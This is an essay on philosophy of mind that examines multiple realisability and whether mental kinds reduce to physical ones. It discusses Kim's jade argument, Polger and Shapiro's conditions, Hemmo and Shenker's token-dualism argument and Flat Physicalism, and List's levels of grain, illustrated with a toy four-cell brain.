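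Fodor did not claim to have proved any of this about the brain. He relied on researchers having found, by 1974, only very rough correspondences between psychological and neurological types. Neuroscientists have found many more since, so that part of his case needs updating. The money example also has a weakness as a model for minds, because a piece of paper is money due to a social arrangement outside it, while it is at least more natural to look for hunger inside the animal.

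### Identities for one kind of system at a time

In 1969, David Lewis replied to Putnam by comparing pain to a winning lottery number. Suppose someone says that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61. These claims contradict each other unless they are relative to a week, so that each week has one winning number, 03 won this week, and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Each identity holds only for one kind of nervous system, so a physical difference between human pain and octopus pain would not refute either.

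Scientists accept identities of this sort for temperature. In a gas, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. In a solid, the molecules can only vibrate around fixed positions, so temperature involves the energy of their vibrations. In a plasma, the molecules have broken apart, and temperature is different again. A vacuum has no molecules, but it can still have a temperature because it can contain radiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that temperature is nonetheless the textbook case of reduction, so multiple realisation can't rule out reduction in general.

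Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, turned Lewis's suggestion into a general account of "local reduction". The bridge laws have the form "If x has structure S, then x is in pain if and only if x is in physical state P", with a different P for each S. Kim thinks anyone who says physical states realise mental ones is committed to such laws. An engineer building a creature with a psychology would have to know which physical states to put in, and these would have to be sufficient and necessary for the mental states in a creature of that design.

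One main objection to local reduction is that the structures may have to be defined very narrowly. A person's brain changes with age, learning and injury, and Terence Horgan has suggested that different neural states might realise the same belief even in one person at one moment. Kim replies that if people varied that much, neuroscientists would not get useful results by studying a few brains and generalising to the rest. He adds that even if people did vary that much, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. But narrower structures make the type identities less general, and an identity that holds only for one person at one time is hardly more general than the claim that her particular headache is a brain event.

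Ned Block raised the other objection by asking what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim first answers that they share a causal role, and that functionalists, who define pain by its role, can't demand more. His more radical answer is that they have only the concept of pain in common, and that no single property corresponds to it. Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, objects that something must still explain why dogs and people both fall under the concept. A reductionist can give a better answer by appealing to the causal role, but this brings back the general, functional kind that local reduction was supposed to replace.

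Physicists have a general definition of temperature that covers gases, solids, plasmas and radiation. It is based on how much a system's entropy (roughly, a measure of how many microstates are compatible with its macrostate) rises when the system gains a little energy. So these systems share a physical property after all, though a more abstract one than mean kinetic energy. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* (2005) distinguishes minimal from deep variability. A property has minimal variability if either of two different physical properties is enough for it and neither is necessary. It has deep variability if, in addition, no single physical property accompanies it in every case as a matter of law.

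The four-particle gas has only minimal variability, because all the microstates with a mean energy of 3 have that physical property in common. If pain is like this, the octopus does not threaten type identity, and identity theorists have been looking for pain at the wrong grain. Putnam and Fodor need deep variability. Endicott reports that anti-reductionists find it plausible because electrical charges in silicon and flashes of light in an optical device can carry out the same calculation, and nobody has found a physical condition that all adding machines share.

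### Jade and pain

Kim argues that deep variability is a problem for psychology too, and compares pain to jade. Jewellers use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look similar but have different chemical structures. Suppose geologists examine millions of pieces of jade, find that all of them are green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is. "Jade is green" therefore combines two separate claims, one about each mineral, so observations of jade can't support it in the way they normally support a law.

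Kim also shows what would go wrong if scientists were less strict. Suppose that observations of emeralds support "All emeralds are green". The same observations fit "Everything that is an emerald or a raven is green". If they supported that as well, they would support everything that follows from it, including "All ravens are green". To prevent this, Kim requires the members of a scientific kind to be similar in the right ways.

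Suppose that pain is neural state N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles and N₃ in Martians, and that these states have nothing relevant in common. Psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If human wiring explains this, the finding gives them no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim concludes that Fodor faces a dilemma. Pain occurs exactly when N₁-or-N₂-or-N₃ occurs. If that disjunction is fit to appear in laws, Fodor has no reason to reject it as the physical kind that matches pain. If it is too varied to appear in laws, then so is pain, and there are only separate sciences of human, reptile and Martian pain, with no general science of pain to protect from reduction.

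Colin Klein found some support for this in materials science. Researchers have learned a good deal about brittle steel and about brittle glass, but little of what they learn about one applies to the other. If brittleness is typical, scientists can often do without a general kind that covers physically different systems.

Temperature is a counterexample to any broad version of Kim's argument, though. Heat flows from hotter things to colder things, and experiments with gases and solids are good evidence that radiation will behave the same way. Kim could fairly answer that all hot things share a physical property. But then his dilemma applies only to mental kinds whose physical realizations share no such property, and it doesn't show that any actual mental kind is like that.

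Pain also differs from jade. Jewellers group jadeite and nephrite together for features such as colour and hardness, but no process shaped the two minerals to share those features. Natural selection could have given octopuses and people different mechanisms for the same task, such as protecting an injured limb. If so, some discoveries about pain in one species would be evidence about the other, because any mechanism that does the task well must have certain features. For instance, it should learn to avoid what caused the injury. Other details, such as how long the anxiety lasts, could still depend on the mechanism. Psychologists would then have a general science of pain with fewer laws than Fodor hoped for, along with a lot of science specific to each mechanism.

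### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, doubt that the same mental state occurs in very different brains. They argue that philosophers have compared mental states at a coarse grain and brain states at a fine one. For example, philosophers count a person and an octopus as both hungry because both look for food, even though they differ in what they look for, how they look for it and when they stop.

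The four-particle gas illustrates the mistake. If one quantity is described by its mean and another by the full list of energies, the same mean matches hundreds of different lists. This variety disappears if both descriptions use means or both use lists. In a 1997 version of the paper, Bechtel and Mundale say that either grain is acceptable, as long as it is the same for the mind and the brain.

They also argue that neuroscientists treat different brains as the same. In 1909, Korbinian Brodmann published a map that divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He had compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and he gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded across species. Scientists who study human vision still rely heavily on macaques. Brain imaging researchers average results from many people to reduce noise, and the average would be useless if each person's brain did the same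 task in a different place.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all of Brodmann's species were mammals. Mammals inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so we should expect their brains to be similar. Shapiro made this criticism in 2008, although he shares many of Bechtel and Mundale's doubts. The best place to look for multiple realisation is in brains with different evolutionary histories that support similar mental abilities, and the octopus is still the obvious example. Carrie Figdor has also argued that brain imaging provides evidence both for and against multiple realisation. Neuroscientists often find that the same task activates different areas in different people, or in one person on different occasions. They use the biological term "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can do the same job.

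The idea of matching grains also has a problem. Vision, colour vision and three-pigment colour vision form a series from coarse to fine, but the blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* questions whether there is a comparable series for the brain. Without one, it isn't clear what "the same grain" means. A finer grain also doesn't always reveal more variety. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains but form long-term memories using much the same chain of molecules inside their neurons. Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins in this chain, and the genes for them, vary between species. Whether these animals form memories in the same way therefore depends on whether we compare brain regions, chains of molecules or the exact structure of proteins.

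The charge succeeds against a careless use of Putnam's argument, because pointing out that octopus brains look different from ours isn't enough to show that hunger is multiply realised. But it doesn't follow that the variety disappears whenever mental and physical states are described at the same grain. A physical description could become so coarse that it mentions only which states cause which others. It would then match the mental description well, but only because it had become a functional description. How much detail a comparison of minds should keep is a separate question.

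### Polger and Shapiro's conditions

Polger and Shapiro have tried to say exactly which differences count. In simplified form, two things A and B are a case of multiple realisation if and only if they meet four conditions:

1. The science of the realised kind, such as psychology, classifies A and B as the same.
2. The science of the realisers, such as neuroscience, classifies them as different.
3. The features that make A and B different realisers are among the features by which they do the thing they have in common.
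4. The difference between the realisers is more than the difference behind ordinary individual variation in how well or in what way A and B do it.

Shapiro's favourite example is the corkscrew. A red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design also fail, because the metal only needs to be rigid enough and both are. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings are better candidates, because they pull the cork by different means. Polger and Shapiro say that multiple realisers must be "differently the same", and they accept that the camera eye and the compound eye of an insect meet this requirement.

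Rewired ferrets, a famous case in this literature, don't show that the same mental state occurs in physically different brains. Early in the animals' development, experimenters redirected nerve fibres from the eyes so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see to some extent, which suggested that either kind of cortex can realise vision. But they did worse than normal ferrets on visual tests, so the two groups didn't have quite the same ability. Polger adds that the rewired ferrets' auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomical features of visual cortex. The similarities and differences in vision were therefore matched by similarities and differences in the brain.

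In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro conclude that clear cases of multiple realization are much rarer than philosophers have supposed. They defend a modest identity theory, which holds that the best overall account of psychology and neuroscience makes substantial use of identities between mental and neural kinds. They allow for some exceptions.

Critics have attacked both the theory and the test. Endicott complained in 2017 that a book defending mind–brain identities contained hardly any examples of them. Umut Baysan objected that Polger and Shapiro had changed the rules by asking functionalists to defend a claim about all mental kinds while identity theorists had to defend only some identities. Polger and Shapiro's theory claims more than that some identities hold, since it concerns the best overall account, but it is much weaker than the theory Putnam attacked in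 1967, which a single exception would have refuted.

Another critic, Danny Booth, pointed out that scientists often regard what counts as one mental kind as a question for philosophers. If so, the first condition relies on scientists to answer a question they have left to others. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that the conditions suit corkscrews better than living things. Biologists study robustness, the capacity of a system to keep doing its job when its underlying mechanisms change. The fourth condition would probably exclude many such cases, although they look like what Putnam had in mind.

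Aizawa's idea of compensatory differences also challenges the view that real cases are rare. A wire's electrical resistance goes up with its length and down with its thickness. If one wire is twice as long as another of the same metal and has twice the cross-section, the two have exactly the same resistance. The differences affect how each wire comes to have that resistance, but they cancel out. If neurons can compensate in this way, different brains could have exactly the same function, not just a vaguely similar one.

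### A lobster's stomach and a chick's brain

The best-known evidence that neurons can compensate comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A small group of neurons there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which several muscles contract in a fixed order to filter food. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with three model cells. They combined different versions of the cells in 150 ways and varied the strengths of the seven connections between them, running more than 20 million versions of the circuit in total.

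About a fifth of these produced a rhythm with the cells firing in the right order. About 450,000, or roughly 2% of the total, also had timings within the range measured in real lobsters. Circuits in this group could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different cell properties and connection strengths. Prinz, Bucher and Marder suggested that real animals might differ just as much.

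The result fits the idea of a coarse-grained state well. The rhythm is a macrostate that a huge and varied set of combinations of settings can produce. But about 98% of the combinations simulated failed to produce a realistic rhythm, so the details matter, even though no single combination is required. It is also doubtful that this counts as multiple realisation by Polger and Shapiro's standards. The circuits seem to satisfy the third condition, since a change in one setting can make up for a change in another. However, they all have the same three types of cell and the same wiring plan, so a neuroscientist could reasonably classify them as variants of one circuit, in which case they would fail the second condition. A stomach rhythm is also not a mental state. The simulations make it implausible that a mental type could be identical to one exact combination of settings in a neural circuit,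 but few identity theorists would claim that it is.

Comparisons between species come closer to Putnam's question. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, but circuits in their pallium process sights and sounds in much the same sequence of steps. The researchers tracked the formation of these circuits and compared gene activity in individual cells. They found that neurons at corresponding steps form at different times and in different regions in the three species, and that the gene activity of the developing excitatory neurons diverges early. They concluded that birds and mammals probably evolved these circuits separately.

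This is better evidence for Putnam than the lobster simulations, because the animals differ in how they build the circuit and not just in its settings. But in the same year, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found more similarity when they compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in the brain cells of birds and mammals. Inhibitory neurons were very similar, while excitatory neurons ranged from similar to quite different. An identity theorist could also point out that if the same circuit evolved twice, it is a physical structure that both animals share. On that view, a chick and a mouse that hear the same sound would be like two gases with the same mean energy. To show that hearing has deep variability, an anti-reductionist would need animals that hear in the same way without sharing even the circuit, and a reason to think that their hearing is the same.

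## Does multiple realisability let dualism back in?

Suppose researchers found two animals that heard in exactly the same way although their brains had no relevant physical feature in common. Fodor would say that hearing is not a physical type, but that this is consistent with physicalism because each case of hearing would still be a physical event. Hemmo and Shenker argue in *Why Functionalism Is a Form of ‘Token-Dualism’* that such a discovery would show that dualism is true.

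### Three tokens

Hemmo and Shenker's argument compares three token brain states. A belongs to a person in pain, B to an octopus in exactly the same kind of pain, and C to an animal that isn't in pain. Physically, all three are equally unlike one another. The argument needs this condition because if A and B shared a physical feature that C lacked, pain could simply be that feature. Hemmo and Shenker call multiple realisation "genuine" only when A and B share no such feature.

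1. A and B are cases of pain, and C is not.
2. Some fact about them makes this so.
3. If physicalism is true, physics describes every fact about A, B and C.
4. A and B share no relevant physical feature that C lacks.
5. So the fact that makes A and B cases of pain is not physical, and physicalism is false.

Hemmo and Shenker add that this non-physical fact must be present in every case, because people notice a pain when they have it, without comparing it with other pains, and would notice it even if no other pain ever occurred. Hemmo and Shenker call this conclusion token dualism and leave open whether the extra element is a property or a substance. Token dualism contradicts Fodor's position, because it means that irreducible types require partly non-physical tokens.

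In *Flat Physicalism*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) consider the possibility that A and B belong together only because both appear on a list of the states that count as pain. If the list is part of the physical world, a complete physical description includes it, and A and B have something physical in common after all. If it isn't, something non-physical exists. Fodor admitted in 1997 that he didn't know why there should be large-scale regularities in a world of such varied small-scale events, and called his conclusion "molto mysterioso". Hemmo and Shenker think that what Fodor found mysterious is really dualism.

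They claim to have proved only that if genuine multiple realisation occurs, dualism is true. Whether it occurs is, they think, an empirical question. They don't claim to have refuted dualism, and they don't mean the word as an insult.

### Less than physics, never more

Hemmo and Shenker call their view Flat Physicalism. It starts from the idea that a microstate is complete, so if physics already describes everything about a gas, nobody can add a further fact about it. In an earlier paper, *Flat Physicalism*, Shenker (2017) concludes that any different description must contain less information.

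A true partial description picks out what they call an aspect of the microstate. The mean energy of a gas and the volume it fills are both aspects. Shenker's everyday example is a cork floating in a glass of water. "Floating cork" names an aspect of the physical state of the glass and its contents, and countless other arrangements of particles would share it. All the arrangements that share this aspect form a macrostate, but only one of them is actual at any moment. A thermometer interacts with the gas's actual state, not with the other states the gas might have been in.

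Two brains are therefore in the same type of mental state if and only if they share the right aspect, however much they differ otherwise. Hemmo and Shenker complain that philosophers since Putnam have often taken type identity to require the entire microstate to be the same. They regard that requirement as a bad version of physicalism. On their view, any accurate coarse-graining is a type identity. For example, the temperature of an ideal gas is the mean energy of its molecules, not something that arises from it or correlates with it. The view is "flat" because the coarse and fine descriptions are about the same facts, so reality has no higher levels.

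Every microstate has infinitely many aspects, and most of them have no name in any science. According to Hemmo and Shenker, the sciences pick out the aspects that change in regular ways and that human sense organs and instruments respond to. These regularities can look very different from the underlying laws, as in the system of six microstates that followed a strict law although its two coarse states did not. A being that knew the whole microstate of the universe could work out in advance which regularities people would find. People can't, so they have to discover them by doing biology or psychology, and Hemmo and Shenker think those sciences need no more independence from physics than this.

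### Money and The Device

Money looks like a problem for this view, since Fodor's shells and dollar bills share no obvious physical aspect that a chair lacks. Hemmo and Shenker solve it by adding another physical system, called The Device. From its ready state, The Device's pointer moves to "this is money" when it interacts with the shells or the dollar bill, and to "this isn't money" when it interacts with the chair. The shells plus The Device and the bill plus The Device then share a physical aspect, the pointer's position. Being money is a feature of these larger systems, not of the shells or the bill alone.

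In real life, people play the role of The Device. Growing up in a society leaves their brains in a state that makes them treat certain objects as money, and they easily overlook their own part in grouping these objects together. So money only seems to be multiply realised. Hemmo and Shenker allow that temperature might work in the same way, if gases and systems of magnetic spins turned out to have nothing in common except their effect on a thermometer. The general definition of temperature in terms of entropy suggests that they do share something, though it is quite abstract.

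By hypothesis, the shells and the bill share no relevant property for the Device to measure. Hemmo and Shenker therefore attribute its matching responses to coincidence or to the way the universe began, and they admit that this sounds strange. There seem to be more ordinary explanations. A vending machine can accept two very different coins because an engineer built two detectors into it, and people can accept both shells and banknotes because they have learned about each. Shenker doesn't explain the Device this way because, if the shells and the bill both have the power to move the pointer, that power is a physical property they share, contrary to the hypothesis.

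The Device can't do the same for pain. If being in pain were a feature of a person together with some external device, there would be no fact about whether Ann had a headache until a device had examined her. Hemmo and Shenker find this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. They also say that putting the device inside Ann doesn't help. If its states in Ann and in the octopus share a physical aspect, that aspect could be what pain is. If they don't, another observer has to group them. Shenker compares this to the homunculus fallacy of explaining how people see by imagining a little person in the head who looks at a picture. The regress ends only if some observer's states share a physical aspect, and a physicalist could have said that about the first observer.

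So Hemmo and Shenker think psychology differs from economics and biology. On their view, if a mental state appears to be multiply realised, somebody has made a mistake, the research is unfinished, or dualism is true.

### Functional roles

A functionalist will answer that A and B have their function in common. Hemmo and Shenker reply by applying their argument to processes. Physics describes a sequence of microstates as completely as it describes a single one, so they treat a functional role as a set of sequences. Suppose two sequences count as performing the same function and a third doesn't. Either the first two share a physical aspect, in which case functionalism is a type identity theory, or they don't, in which case something non-physical has to group them.

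Functionalists can accept the first option without giving up much. One system might go through states 1, 2 and 3 and then back to 1, while another, made of different materials, goes through a, b and c and then back to a. The first system's states need not resemble the second's, but both sequences repeat after three steps, and anyone who knew the physics of either system could see that its sequence repeats. If a pattern like this counts as a physical aspect, creatures made of different materials can share both a functional role and a physical aspect. The functionalist would have to stop saying that mental types are not physical types, but would not have become a dualist.

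Shenker's remark about the power to move the pointer also helps the functionalist. If the power to produce an effect is a physical property, then presumably so is the power to cause wincing and avoidance. Shenker says that if the function A and B share is physical, there is no multiple realisation. Many functionalists would be happy with that, since they were arguing against people who identified pain with one kind of neural firing.

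### A brain with four cells

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as an aspect. A toy brain with four cells, each either on or off, has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 microstates. In the microstate 1100, for example, the first two cells are on and the other two are off. Let M be the state of having at least two cells on. Eleven of the microstates have M: six with two cells on, four with three, and one with all four.

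The microstates 1100 and 0011 both have M but differ in all four cells, while 0000 doesn't have M and differs from each of them in only two. Compared cell by cell, then, 1100 is more like 0000 than like 0011. Similarly, any two of 1100, 1010 and 0000 differ in exactly two cells, but only the first two have M. This requires nothing non-physical, because we can tell whether a microstate has M by counting its active cells, without a list or any knowledge of the other microstates.

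Hemmo and Shenker would agree, because having at least two cells on is an aspect. They would call this a type identity, not genuine multiple realisation. That is fair, but it shows how strong their condition for multiple realisation is. A person and an octopus must share no relevant aspect at any grain, however abstract, so having different neurons, chemistry and wiring isn't enough. Nothing biologists have found comes close to establishing this. Fodor's claim that the realisers share no physical natural kind is much weaker.

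Now suppose someone draws three microstates at random, 1100, 0010 and 0111, and let R be the state of being in one of those three. R is also a function of the microstate, because each microstate either has it or doesn't. Hemmo and Shenker (2022) write that every function of the microstate represents an aspect. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide sixteen microstates into those that have some feature and those that don't, so by this definition the toy brain has 65,536 yes-or-no aspects, including R.

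If every function of a creature's microstate counts as an aspect of it, nothing that supervenes on the physical can be genuinely multiply realised. Supervenience guarantees that whether a creature is in pain is a function of its microstate, as long as the microstate includes everything relevant. All creatures in pain would therefore share an aspect that no other creature has. For anyone who accepts supervenience, "If there is genuine multiple realisation, dualism is true" would then be true only because genuine multiple realisation is impossible. Hemmo and Shenker say that multiple realisation is impossible by definition if there is always some aspect in common, so they limit the discussion to relevant aspects, meaning ones that might explain why the cases belong together. They don't give a general rule for finding them.

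A causal rule seems better than a symmetry rule. M passes the symmetry test because it depends only on how many cells are on, so rearranging the cells doesn't change it, whereas every rearrangement disturbs R. But only 32 of the 65,536 aspects pass, and "the first cell is on", which is obviously a physical feature, isn't one of them. For the causal rule, suppose a fifth cell switches on whenever at least two of the original four are on. Then M affects what the brain does next. With more complicated wiring, the fifth cell could respond to R instead. Either way, the brain's physical wiring determines which groups of microstates matter.

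So the selection of relevant aspects needn't bring in anything non-physical. But once only some functions count as relevant, the final step of the argument no longer follows. In the original brain, without a fifth cell, R is relevant to nothing, but the arrangement 0010 is enough for the brain to have R. Hemmo and Shenker suggest testing a classification by asking whether Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows every physical fact, could make it. A demon who knew what "R" meant could classify brains by whether they have R, so R is physical even though it is useless. Similarly, even if A and B share no aspect that physicists would care about, they needn't share anything non-physical.

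The argument does succeed against a more extreme view. Suppose that a creature with the toy brain felt the same vivid pain in each of the three microstates from the hat and in no others, and that nothing about its wiring or behaviour connected those three. Being in R would not explain why these states are painful. Additional laws would have to link them to pain, and these would be what Feigl called nomological danglers. Hemmo and Shenker say that their argument has nothing to do with the "hard problem" of why brain processes come with experience. But it is most convincing if pain is a single uniform feeling that A and B share beyond anything they do, and less convincing for memory or belief, which may be no more unified than money or hurricanes.

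### Replies and revisions

*Why Functionalism Is a Form of ‘Token-Dualism’* appeared in 2022 in *Levels of Reality in Science and Philosophy*, a volume that Hemmo and Shenker edited with Stavros Ioannidis and Gal Vishne. Another contributor, Gualtiero Piccinini, also thinks of mental properties as aspects, but he keeps multiple realisability. In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, a blog post about his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, he explains that tokens of one higher-level type can be aspects of many types of mechanism.

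Piccinini (2022), in *An Egalitarian Account of Composition and Realization*, describes a higher-level property as an aspect of its realiser that stays the same under some changes in the realiser. M fits this description, since swapping the first two cells with the last two turns 1100 into 0011 and preserves M. Piccinini could call this multiple realisation. Hemmo and Shenker would not, but they acknowledge that others use the term this way and see no point in arguing about terminology, so much of this disagreement is verbal. Piccinini also denies that the realiser is more fundamental than its aspects. Hemmo and Shenker would reject this, but the dispute doesn't affect whether aspects are something extra. His appeal to invariance also doesn't settle which aspects are relevant, because R is invariant under some changes too, such as from 1100 to 0010.

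John Heil, another critic of levels of reality, has long denied that A and B need to share any one property. In his view, "is in pain" can be true of a person because of one physical property and true of an octopus because of another, somewhat similar one, just as "is red" is true of objects with slightly different shades. Shenker's answer is that similarity always consists in sharing some coarser aspect. Heil can deny this. Scarlet and crimson are similar, but it isn't obvious that this is because each contains some third thing. If he is right, step 2 of the argument is misleading, since A and B might be cases of pain because of different facts.

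The argument also relies on a clear idea of what "physical" means, and Carl Hempel pointed out a dilemma in defining it. Today's physics is almost certainly incomplete, so if "physical" means "described by today's physics", physicalism is probably false. If it means "described by a finished physics", nobody knows what physicalism means. This is a problem for Flat Physicalism, which identifies everything with the complete microstate. *Hempel’s Dilemma Not Only for Physicalism*, which Erez Firt wrote with Hemmo and Shenker, argues that the same dilemma affects every theory, including dualism, that explains experience by a deep structure scientists may later revise. The paper doesn't try to solve the dilemma. Its argument is a reasonable defence against dualists, but "non-physical" still has a clear meaning only relative to a particular physics. If physicists one day added a fundamental property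 that A and B shared and C lacked, the likeness between A and B would no longer count as non-physical in the three-token argument.

*Einstein Was Not a Flat Physicalist* (2025) objects to the classical physics behind the theory. Hemmo and Shenker mostly discuss a world in which every system has its own list of positions and velocities. In quantum mechanics, systems can be entangled, so that the whole has a definite state but its parts have no complete states of their own. A brain may therefore have no microstate to coarse-grain. Shenker instead uses the quantum state of the whole universe. The paper argues that this fails because macrostates are robust patterns, not functions of microstates, but adds that this undermines only classical Flat Physicalism and not physicalism. These two claims seem incompatible. If two universes could have the same total quantum state but contain different patterns,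 supervenience would fail, and so would most versions of physicalism. The objection is more plausible as a warning that a brain's mental state may not depend on the brain's state alone.

Neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, is a popular source of evidence for multiple realisation. In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) examined cases of such reorganisation and concluded that they do not support multiple realisability, because the ability comes from mechanisms the brain already had. Evidence of this kind can remove a reason to believe in multiple realisation. It is much harder to imagine evidence that would establish genuine multiple realisation and so, by Hemmo and Shenker's reasoning, dualism, because researchers who found no common feature could always look for a more abstract one.

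### Why supervenience is not enough

If Hemmo and Shenker are right, a view can include supervenience and still be dualist. This would matter even to people with no interest in multiple realisability, because philosophers often state physicalism as the claim that everything supervenes on the physical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But emergentists accept supervenience, which is a simpler reason to think it is too weak to define physicalism.

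In the 1920s, emergentists such as C. D. Broad held that matter arranged in complex ways can acquire new fundamental properties, which nobody could have deduced from the parts and their arrangement. Broad thought that laws of nature connected each arrangement with its new property, so creatures with the same arrangement would always have the same property. Suppose such a law gives the toy brain a feeling, F, whenever at least two cells are on. F and M are present in the same eleven microstates and absent from the same five. Both supervene on the cells, but F also needs Broad's law, whereas the cells alone are enough for M.

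A physicalist can strengthen supervenience by requiring it to hold in every possible world, not only under the actual laws. That excludes F if Broad's law could have been different, but it doesn't exclude necessitation dualism or the view of an emergentist who thinks the laws of nature couldn't have been different. In 1993, Terence Horgan asked for "superdupervenience", supervenience that a materialist could explain without adding anything to the physical world. The word caught on, but a physicalist still has to show how to meet the requirement.

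Jessica Wilson (2020), reviewing Kevin Morris's *Physicalism Deconstructed*, gives a more demanding definition of physicalism, as the view that physical goings-on, usually in very complex combinations, are a complete metaphysical basis for everything else. The cells are not a complete basis for F. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a basis complete. Some say that the physical facts ground the mental ones, and Wilson has proposed that a mental state has a subset of the causal powers of its realiser. Derk Pereboom, whose proposal is closer to the toy brain, identifies mental properties with compositional properties, which a thing has solely because of what its parts are like and how they are related. M is a compositional property, but F isn't.

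Andrew Melnyk's account uses realisation, but he insists that being realised by something physical is not enough. Suppose that part of the role of pain is to cause a feeling, and that only a special non-physical law connects brain states with feelings. A brain state could then fill the role and so realise pain, but only with the help of that law. Melnyk therefore requires physical realisation, in which physical facts and physical laws by themselves guarantee that something fills the role. This gives non-reductive physicalists an answer to the three-token argument. A and B are both cases of pain because each meets the same condition, and the physics of each guarantees that it does, even if they meet it in completely different ways. A dualist can still deny that meeting such a condition is all there is to being in pain, but that objection applies equally to Ann alone and doesn't depend on comparing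 her with an octopus.

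## Does a coarse description need a mind to draw it?

The toy brain has M, the state of having at least two active cells, solely because of what its four cells are doing. But the brain has 65,536 yes-or-no features, and a person picked out M from among them. If a mental state is a group of brain microstates, something may have to group them, and the obvious candidate is a mind. Howard Robinson has based an argument for property dualism on this worry.

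### Robinson's regress

In the archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dualism, Robinson argues that predicate dualism leads to property dualism once psychology is among the sciences whose terms have no physical translation. Physicalists usually think they can accept predicate dualism.

In his view, a completed physics would describe the world as it is, regardless of what anyone cared about. Any science that reduces to physics would share this objectivity. An irreducible science depends partly on real similarities between things and partly on the interests of the people who devised it. Hurricanes do resemble one another, but creatures who were indifferent to the weather would have no reason to treat them as a single kind of thing. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

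1. An irreducible science groups things partly according to somebody's interests.
2. Only minds have interests of this sort.
3. Psychology is an irreducible science.
4. So physical events count as mental only from the perspective of some mind.
5. If that mind also consists of physical events, they count as a mind only from the perspective of some mind, and so on.

Robinson thinks that a physicalist could stop this regress by reducing psychology to physics, because minds would then make sense "from the bottom up". But he considers psychology one of the sciences least likely to reduce. He concludes that mental acts have properties of their own, which don't depend on anyone's way of seeing matter. A dualist can accept that hurricanes are partly a matter of perspective, because dualists think the perspective belongs to a mind that isn't itself a grouping of matter.

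The October 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry keeps this argument almost word for word, along with the warning that both of its main steps are controversial. Elsewhere, the entry calls predicate dualism "perfectly compatible with materialism". Anyone convinced by Robinson would have to reject that claim, at least for psychology.

The argument works best against the words-only reading of the coarse-graining claim. If being in pain were just being something that speakers find it convenient to call "pain", pain would require speakers, and finding something convenient is already a mental state. The argument works less well against the view that pain is a real but unspecific property of the brain. Ann may need an interest in headaches to have the word "headache", but it doesn't follow that she needs that interest to have a headache. Robinson himself writes of the "real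 patterns" that hurricanes share, and storms had those patterns long before any animal cared about the weather.

Robinson could reply that similarities are easy to find. The microstates 1100, 0010 and 0111, drawn at random in the last section, are similar in that all three belong to R. If M is a better category than R only because people find it more interesting, then the difference between a real kind and an arbitrary list still depends on minds. So a physicalist needs to find a difference between groupings that would exist even if nobody were interested in any of them.

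### Levels of grain

*Levels* (List 2019) defines coarse-graining precisely. The definition starts with a set Ω of possible worlds, though the possible states of one system would also work. A partition of Ω divides it into cells, so that every world is in exactly one cell. One partition is at least as fine as another if each of its cells lies entirely within a cell of the other. A map then takes each finer cell to the coarser cell containing it. A set of partitions, together with these maps, is a system of levels of grain.

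For the toy brain, the finest partition puts each of the 16 microstates in its own group. A coarser partition sorts them by how many brain cells are on, giving five groups with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members. An even coarser one has only two groups, M and not-M. The map from five groups to two takes "none on" and "one on" to not-M and the other three to M. These three partitions can be ordered from finest to coarsest, but some partitions can't be ordered this way. Sorting the microstates by whether the first brain cell is on is neither finer nor coarser than sorting them by M, because 1000 and 1100 have the same first cell but differ in M, while 1100 and 0011 both have M but differ in their first cell.

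List says the most natural interpretation of these levels is epistemic, meaning they represent what somebody can tell apart. Decision theorists, for instance, use partitions to model awareness. A person who is unaware of some feature can't distinguish worlds that have it from worlds that don't. This seems to support Robinson, but nothing in the definition requires an observer. David Lewis used partitions to define subject matters, such as the seventeenth century. Two worlds belong in the same group if their seventeenth centuries are exact duplicates, or if neither has one, whether or not anyone can tell the worlds apart.

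The 16 microstates of the toy brain can be partitioned in 10,480,142,147 ways, and nobody has thought about most of them. In this sense, groupings don't need a mind to draw them. But this shows little, because R also belongs to one of these partitions.

The definition also doesn't settle whether a level is physical. List contrasts levels of grain with ontological levels, each of which has its own set of worlds. A psychological world specifies all the psychological facts and nothing else. Each physical world determines one psychological world, but that world need not be a group of physical worlds. In his later paper on levels of description and reality, List allows that psychological worlds might include non-physical facts that supervene on the physical ones. His framework therefore covers both the temperature and the lamp wired to a thermometer.

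*Extending List's Levels* (Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz 2019) corrects some details of this framework and gives an example that is a problem for Robinson's first step. The example is an endless row of lamps, described in a simple language with one basic sentence for each lamp, such as "lamp 0 is on". A higher-level language has a single basic sentence, F, which is true if and only if every lamp is on. The state of the lamps determines whether F is true. But every sentence in the simple language is finite and can mention only finitely many lamps, so no sentence in that language is equivalent to F.

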